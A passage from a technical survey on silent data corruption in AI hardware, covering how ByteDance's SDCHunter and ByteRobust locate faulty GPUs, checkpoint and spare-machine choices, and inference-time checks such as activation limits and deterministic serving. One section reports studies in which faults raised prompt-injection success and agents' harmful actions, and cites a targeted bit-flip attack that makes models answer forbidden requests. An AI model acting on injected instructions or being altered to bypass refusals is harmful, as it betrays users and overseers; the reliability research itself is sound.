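4. SDCHunter compares the hashes of partner groups. A mismatch means that one of the two is faulty.
5. If there is no majority, a third copy runs on spare machines, and the group that disagrees with the other two is the suspect.
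6. The job leaves out the suspect group's machines and resumes from a checkpoint.

Suppose there are eight groups, and groups 2 and 6 are partners. Their hashes match until step 17, when they differ after the third pipeline stage. If the third copy agrees with group 6, group 2 contains the faulty chip. Finding the earliest mismatch is important because groups in the same half combine their gradients at the end of each step, so from step 18 onwards, groups 1, 3 and 4 would also disagree with their partners, although their hardware is healthy.

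SDCHunter uses dual and then triple modular redundancy, with whole groups of GPUs as the copies. The voting works as it does in a flight computer, but it lasts for fewer than 100 steps, or less than 0.01% of a million-step run. Park and colleagues designed SpareTrain, which duplicates every step instead. SDCHunter avoids that extra computation by running copies only after an alarm, so it can't help with corruption that doesn't trigger one.

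Like other forms of voting, the comparison needs at least one healthy copy. Several groups can be faulty at once, as long as they don't all produce the same wrong hash. If they did, ByteDance would fall back on known-good machines and the manufacturer's diagnostics.

### From a group to a single GPU

A suspect group may contain over a hundred GPUs. Once the job has resumed without them, SDCHunter replays the bad step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing the intermediate results. It looks for the first result that differs and identifies the operation and GPU that produced it. Later mismatches are less informative, because a healthy GPU that receives a wrong number will also produce a wrong result.

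Engineers then run the manufacturer's diagnostics on the GPU. If it passes, they replay the saved workload on it many times until they can reproduce the error in a single operation, which the repair team can then test.

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Training resumes within an hour of isolating the suspect group, but isolating the group can take hours, so the job may be down for more than an hour in total. Finding the defective GPU takes less than an hour of offline work, down from several days.

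SDCHunter detected 91% of injected faults in tests, after three steps on average, and always identified the correct GPU. It also detected all the confirmed defective GPUs in ByteDance's records, but this is weaker evidence because those records were compiled partly with SDCHunter.

### Finer checks and disappearing faults

Hashing every intermediate result from the start would make the search simpler, but it would also make each replay much slower:

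| When the software computes hashes | Extra running time | Coverage | What a mismatch identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| When GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and roughly which operation |
| After every operation | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the operation and the wrong result |

With the finest checks, a replay that normally takes an hour would take nearly eight. SDCHunter's own overhead was under 4% in all tests and fell as the cluster grew. For a 150-billion-parameter model, it was 3.75% on 128 GPUs and 1.14% on 512.

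The 5.65% in the table is probably the share of intermediate results that the software hashes, while the 91% that SDCHunter achieved with much the same checks is the share of faults that it detects. Both figures can be right because one hash at the end of a pipeline stage can reveal errors in many earlier operations, as with the fingerprints in AEGIS.

Fine-grained checks can also make a fault disappear. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring to two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors. The monitoring also produced NaNs that had not occurred in the original run, which could have led engineers to investigate the wrong problem. Programmers call a fault a "Heisenbug" if it changes when someone tries to observe it.

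One of the defective Amazon servers also made fewer errors when researchers checked it more closely. Pausing to compute a hash lowers the load on a chip, so the voltage may no longer drop far enough for a slow signal to arrive late.

It is therefore sensible to start with coarse checks that hardly disturb the job and run fine checks only on the suspect group. A GPU that shows no errors under close observation may still be defective.

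### ByteRobust's two groupings

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes ByteRobust, the company's broader system for handling failures, which tries simple remedies first. Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, it resolved 32.52% of failures by removing machines that live monitoring had flagged, 22.70% by restarting the job, and 9.20% by going back to an older version of the code. Only 1.23% required replay.

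ByteRobust treats a failure that goes away after a restart as transient, so some successful restarts may have left a defective GPU in service.

If nothing else works, ByteRobust replays the job twice in small groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first replay uses six groups of four consecutive machines. The second replay groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 6. If the fault reappears in the group with machines 12 to 15 and then in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, ByteRobust identifies machine 13 as faulty because it is the only one in both groups.

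In general, with *n* groups of *m* machines, the faulty machine *x* satisfies

⌊*x*/*m*⌋ = *a* and *x* mod *n* = *b*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of the two groups in which the fault appeared, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. There is exactly one solution if *m* is no larger than *n*, because *m* consecutive numbers then all leave different remainders.

An engineer could instead keep halving the set of suspects, but that would take 11 rounds for 1,200 machines, and the fault would have to reappear in every round. If it has a 90% chance of reappearing in each round, a two-round search succeeds 81% of the time and an 11-round search only 31%.

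The method assumes only one machine is faulty. If two were, faults could appear in two groups each time, leaving up to four suspects, at least two of them healthy. Wan and colleagues say an incident typically involves only one faulty machine.

ByteRobust also removes some of the model's layers to make the replay faster. Zheng and colleagues avoid this in SDCHunter because many defects appear only with particular operations and data. However, ByteRobust works without a healthy copy to compare with, as long as the fault causes a visible failure.

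### Faults that refuse to reappear

Both systems depend on the chip making another error during the replay. Zheng and colleagues estimated how the cost of finding a GPU with the usual replay method depends on how often its errors visibly change the loss:

| Visible errors | Average steps before one appears | Corrupted checkpoints | Computing needed to find the GPU, as a share of the whole training run |
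|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | At most 1 | 0.029% |
| 1 step in 100 | 100 | About 1 | 2.9% |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 or more | 29% |
| 1 step in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 or more | 290% |

In the last row, finding one defective GPU would take about three times as much computing as training the model.

SDCHunter is more sensitive because it compares bits and doesn't have to wait for the loss to change. But if a GPU makes an error in one step out of 10,000, a replay of 100 steps has only a 1% chance of catching one. Such short replays therefore seem unlikely to have caught the rarest defects in ByteDance's collection, which produced an error in one replay out of a hundred million. A replay would be more likely to catch errors that come in bursts, since it might fall within the same burst if it ran soon after the alarm. Engineers may also have found some of these defects by testing GPUs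 offline, where they can repeat a workload for as long as they like.

Zheng and colleagues recommend saving the data and settings that triggered an alarm so that engineers can use them in such tests. Without them, engineers may have to rely on general diagnostics, which miss most defective GPUs.

### Choosing a clean checkpoint

Removing the faulty chip does not repair the model, so training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the first error. Engineers often don't know when that error occurred. Checks inside the training step, such as those in AEGIS, show when the errors they catch occurred, but they may have missed earlier errors. A jump in the loss is a poor guide because it can come long after the error.

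ByteRobust can save a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. Each GPU also sends a copy of its share of the training state to a machine outside its groups, so that operators can remove a whole group without losing part of the model. Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a crash, but they help less with silent corruption because the newest checkpoints are the most likely to contain the damage, so operators also need to keep some older ones.

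If training is deterministic, engineers can check whether a checkpoint is clean by recomputing it from an earlier one. Suppose a job saved checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 1,100, and engineers are confident that the first is clean. They can load it on healthy machines in the original layout, train for 100 steps and compare the result with the saved checkpoint from step 1,100. If every bit matches, the saved checkpoint is clean too.

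The test has to start from a clean checkpoint, because a replay from a damaged one would reproduce the damage exactly. But starting from step 1,000 means repeating the work the engineers hoped to save. They may as well resume training from there, unless another cluster can run the test in the meantime.

Going back to a checkpoint that is certain to be clean isn't always worthwhile. The faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected each set training back by 30 to 40 steps, so repeating 1,000 steps to undo one of them would waste far more work than it saved. But some errors do lasting damage, and a defective chip has often made more than one error. A reasonable compromise is to remove the chip, resume from a fairly recent checkpoint, and go further back if the loss or gradients still look abnormal.

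### Removing machines and using spares

While engineers look for the faulty chip, the rest of the cluster may be idle. An hour's delay wastes 10,000 GPU-hours on a 10,000-GPU job, whereas leaving out 128 suspect GPUs for a whole day loses about 3,000. Both ByteDance systems therefore remove more machines than necessary and identify the healthy ones later.

Wan and colleagues describe a job that hung while testing a model. ByteRobust compared what the program was doing on each machine and traced the hang to a pipeline spanning six of them. It removed all six and restarted the job with replacements. Several days of stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective cores.

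The replacements came from a pool of spare machines that had already passed a self-check and loaded the software. ByteRobust sizes the pool to cover the number of simultaneous failures on 99% of days, assuming that machines fail independently. The failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run works out at 0.43% of eight-GPU machines per day. At that rate, a 1,200-machine job would average about five failures a day and need roughly 11 spares to cover 99% of days.

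That is less than 1% of the cluster, but the calculation may not allow enough spares for silent corruption. If a suspect group occupies 16 machines, replacing it would use all 11 spares and leave the job five machines short. The job could continue with one fewer group, but this would change the order of its additions, so its results would no longer match the original run bit for bit.

Larger clusters need replacements more often. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes a Meta cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. While the cluster trained Meta's Muse Wonder models, interruptions came about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, and later fixes lengthened the interval to more than 54,000. At either rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. Meta still achieved more than 85% goodput, a measure of productive training, in pre-training runs.

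Meta's planners have found that it can pay to leave a large share of the hardware idle. In *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026) model a cluster of 73,728 GPUs in racks of 72:

| | Whole racks as spares only | Eight spare GPUs in every rack as well |
|---|---|---|
| Spare GPUs within racks | 0% | 11.1% |
| Spare racks | 8.6% | 1.4% |
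| Share of total GPU time spent on productive work | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Speed gained by redistributing power | None | 3.4% |

The second arrangement left more GPUs idle but produced about 2% more useful work, because the working GPUs in a rack can use the power that the idle ones don't need. With more reliable hardware or faster repairs, a different arrangement might be better.

The model assumes that the operator detects a fault within 60 seconds. The job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds and takes six minutes to restart, so an average failure wastes

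125 + 60 + 360 = 545 seconds

or about nine minutes. If a defective GPU instead corrupted the model for a day before anyone noticed, and the job had to repeat that day's work, the loss would equal about 160 ordinary failures. Adding more spares would not reduce it, because a spare can replace a chip only after someone has found the fault.

Spares may also be defective, since a short self-check misses many faults. ByteRobust keeps them in a low-power sleep until a job needs them. Some could instead replay workloads that have exposed defects before, which would test the spares and keep known healthy machines ready to act as SDCHunter's third copy.

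## Checking answers in a live inference service

After training a model, engineers copy it onto many servers that answer users' requests, a stage called inference or serving. They can't monitor the loss at this stage, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Going back to a checkpoint doesn't help either, since a user may act on a wrong answer before anyone suspects it. Two healthy servers can also answer the same question differently, because the model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated.

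Serving is safer than training in one respect, because the copies of the model don't combine their results and a defective chip spoils only the requests sent to its own copy. A service would probably have incidents about as often as a training job on the same number of GPUs, but a one-off error might affect only the few dozen requests in progress on one copy. A corrupted weight is worse, because it stays in memory and can affect every later request to that copy until the operator reloads the model.

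### How often a fault changes an answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input, so one wrong token can make the rest of the answer wrong.

Several teams have injected random faults into this process. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports over 13 million injections on tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to translation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compares faults at different stages of an answer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the corruption of individual GPU instructions, which can also crash the program. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*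 (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, models that use software tools and act on the results.

| Team | Model size (parameters) | Fault in each run | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mostly 7–8 billion | One or two bits in a result, or two in a weight | Scores fell by 2.28% on average and 13.09% at worst |
| Huang and colleagues | 3.8–8.5 billion | One bit in a result or a weight | Average accuracy fell by up to 5 percentage points, depending on task and stage |
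| Chai and colleagues | 0.1–3.2 billion | One bit in an instruction's register | 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a different output |
| Rubey and colleagues | 27 billion | Two bits in one weight | Accuracy on smart-home tasks fell from 75.6% to 71.4% |

Most faults therefore leave the answer intact. Few of the abnormal runs in the third row were silent. In a separate set of 3,000 runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions, or about 1.1% of runs if that is the total for all six models. They counted any changed token as a corruption, so the share of seriously wrong answers must be lower.

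The damage from a single fault can differ greatly from the average, depending on the bit, layer and token it affects. When Huang and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of an FP16 number, one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions dropped from 84% to 63%. Flips in other bits left accuracy above 80%. Faults in the last three or four layers did more damage than earlier ones, because fewer layers remained to dampen the error. The damage also varied greatly between tokens. In one maths problem, faults at most steps did almost no harm, but faults at two steps made up to 10% of the answers wrong.

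*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts corrupted answers into gibberish, text that drifts into another language, fluent text with faulty reasoning, and answers that stop too early. At the lowest error rates, the most common type was fluent text with faulty reasoning, which a user might well believe. In programming tasks, gibberish, which a user would recognise at once, became the most common type above one flipped bit per billion, or about 110 flips in a model with seven billion 16-bit weights.

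Models can also recover from errors. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made answers more reliable, because the model could correct a bad token later. In Rubey and colleagues' tests, agents running on two Qwen models still completed the task after about a quarter of malformed tool calls. They never recovered from a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. These storms accounted for 96% of the extra text that faults produced, and an operator could detect them with a simple check for repetition. Other agents carried out valid actions with the wrong numbers, which this check would miss.

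All these experiments used random bit flips, so the results are a better guide to memory errors and radiation than to defective arithmetic units.

### Refusals and other safety-relevant outputs

There is very little evidence on whether random faults weaken a model's safeguards. None of these teams measured how often a fault makes a model answer a request it should refuse, or changes the verdict of a classifier that screens requests. The nearest evidence on classifiers comes from Huang and colleagues' test with yes-or-no questions, in which a calculation fault while the model was producing its first token lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%. A classifier that gives its verdict in one token might be similarly sensitive.

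Rubey and colleagues did measure two other kinds of unsafe behaviour. One was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. Faults barely changed how often these attacks succeeded, with differences of 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points across three models. The other was harmful action in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave:

| Model | Harmful actions without faults | With faults |
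|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

The increase for the first model may be due to chance. The fault-free percentages could all have come from as few as 18 runs, and Rubey and colleagues say that separating the effect of faults from ordinary variation requires more rigorous statistics.

A single fault can still matter. The team took one random fault that had let an attack through and ran the corrupted model on the whole set of prompt-injection tests. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack. The model completed its ordinary tasks about as well as before, so a quality test would not have detected the fault. The team chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so it isn't typical. But if it occurred in a live service, it would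 make every conversation on that copy of the model more vulnerable to prompt injection until someone reloaded the weights.

Attackers who choose which bits to flip can change a model's behavior with very few flips. *LM-Fix* (2025) cites an attack that makes models answer forbidden requests by flipping fewer than 25 bits. Random faults are extremely unlikely to flip the same combination, since a model with 27 billion 16-bit weights has over 400 billion bits.

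### Limiting values and checking the first token

The simplest defence is to limit the size of activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers. In FP16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.0167 into 1,096. If a layer's values normally lie between −4 and 3, the program can treat 1,096 as an error and replace it with the limit.

Setting the limits used to require a profiling run on representative data. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues) instead records the highest and lowest values while the model produces its first token, widens that range somewhat, and applies it to the rest of the answer. It protects only layers where no later operation shrinks an abnormal value before it spreads. This reduced silent corruption by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time.

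However, FT2 leaves the first token unprotected. Its designers consider this risk negligible because the first token takes a small share of the running time. That is reasonable for a long answer but not for a classifier whose whole answer is one token. Limits also miss errors of ordinary size, which made up nearly half of the wrong values in Tung and colleagues' simulated GPU. When a limit does catch an error, clipping makes the value plausible but doesn't restore the correct one.

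Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and starting again if the two differ. The second attempt reuses the KV cache, so users wait only 3.37% longer for an answer to begin. The check caught 82.2% of the harmful calculation faults that the team injected before or during the first token. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache, which both attempts used. The check would also miss a fault that causes the same error both times.

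The checksums that protect matrix multiplication in training also work in inference. Huang and colleagues applied them only to multiplications whose output is no longer than their input, because errors there were less likely to average out. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. They didn't measure the added running time, which could be large because checksums require more memory access and memory already limits the speed of most serving.

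### Why a busy server gives different answers

The most general check is to run a request again on another chip and compare the results, but on most servers healthy chips would often fail it. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model always output the most probable token, so the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

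When a language model answers requests, its results can vary because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to use its hardware efficiently. The model normally uses no atomic additions, which can make results vary in training. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up the numbers for one request on its own. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and then combines the partial sums. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so a user's answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the service.

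A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. When attention combines results for 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four groups of 250 on a quiet server and not split them at all on a busy one. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same group size. If that size is 256, it forms three full groups and puts the remaining 232 tokens in a fourth. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

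The early versions were slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used serving program. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that a single request needing exact repeatability forces its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test.

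Deterministic serving has since become much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernels in advance for the expected workload. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs.

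Without such measures, comparing answers is nearly useless for finding bad chips. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on an ordinary server altered 33 of 1,319 answers to maths problems, or 2.5%. At that rate, if hardware corrupted one answer in a million, comparing answers would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every real corruption.

### Test prompts and repeated requests

When outputs can be compared exactly, an operator can send each server fixed prompts at intervals and compare the outputs with stored ones. It's better to compare the calculated probabilities than the words, because most faults change the probabilities without changing the words. This method works well for detecting corrupted weights, which are still there at the next test. But many models send each token to only a few of their experts, so the prompts must be chosen so that together they reach every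 expert.

The operator can also check the weights by periodically computing their checksum. Most models without mixture-of-experts layers read every weight to generate a token, so the checksum takes roughly as long as generating one extra token.

Test prompts are less suited to catching defects that appear only with particular inputs. To catch these, the operator can rerun a random sample of real requests on another chip and compare the answers. The server has to save the random seed for each request so that the second chip makes the same random choices. LMSYS added such seeds to SGLang. The second chip should also be the same type of GPU in the same arrangement, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the GPU version and the number of GPUs can change answers.

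Repeating a request on a second chip can take less time than answering it the first time. The second chip already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. This requires kernels that produce the same bits either way. Xin and colleagues achieved this in reinforcement learning, where their training program recomputed the probability of every generated token and got exactly the same values.

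An operator who checks only a few requests may not want to change the kernels for everyone. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but fixes the shape of the batch that contains the request being checked. In tests with batches of four, this increased response time by 5.4% to 6.9%, while batch-invariant kernels more than doubled it.

Repeating a sample of requests may never catch a chip that rarely errs. Google's median defective accelerator produces one wrong output every 1,100 hours. An operator who repeats 1% of requests would take over 12 years on average to find a chip like that. But the chip would produce only about 40 wrong outputs in five years of service, which a chat service can probably tolerate.

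### Three bugs that looked like bad hardware

Wrong answers from a live service often come from software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025:

- **Routing:** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
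- **Wrong tokens:** From 25 August, a misconfiguration on TPU servers sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **Compiler:** Also on 25 August, new code triggered a hidden bug in the software that translates programs for TPUs. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

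Users could not distinguish these bugs from a defective chip. Wen and colleagues saw the same drift into other languages when they flipped bits. The routing bug tended to affect the same users repeatedly because the service usually sent their follow-up requests to the same server, and a defective server would have produced the same pattern. The compiler bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, much like the defective GPUs at ByteDance that made fewer errors under close monitoring.

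Anthropic's engineers also struggled to diagnose the problem. Their evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited their access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations, planned to run them continuously on live servers, and added a test for unexpected characters before new software goes into service. *Ekka* (2026) describes a similar delay elsewhere, in which developers took months to trace a serving bug.

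Repeating requests on another chip would have helped only in some cases. If both chips had the same faulty software and batch size, they could have made the same mistake, just as two lockstep cores with the same design error can. A repeat at a different batch size might have exposed the compiler bug. Comparing results across servers still helps distinguish software bugs from hardware defects, since a software bug should appear on many servers after an update, while a hardware defect stays with one machine.

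### When a wrong answer can't wait

A chat service benefits from finding a bad chip even hours later, because it can remove the chip before more users receive wrong answers. A driving computer must catch a dangerous output before it reaches the steering or brakes. A check that takes one second is too slow, because a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time.

Exact comparison is easier in a car than in a live inference service. The manufacturer chooses the program and can fix the batch size, so two runs on healthy hardware can match bit for bit without kernels that adapt to changing traffic. Alcaide and colleagues' scheme, which runs each calculation twice on different GPU cores, depends on this exact match. Limits on activations are also fast enough for driving, but they can't replace the second run because they miss moderate errors.

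Like the car, an agent running in an ordinary data centre can do harm that no later check will undo, for example by transferring money or deleting files. But these actions rarely need to happen within milliseconds, so the operator can hold them until a second chip has repeated the request, and let ordinary conversation through with only occasional checks.
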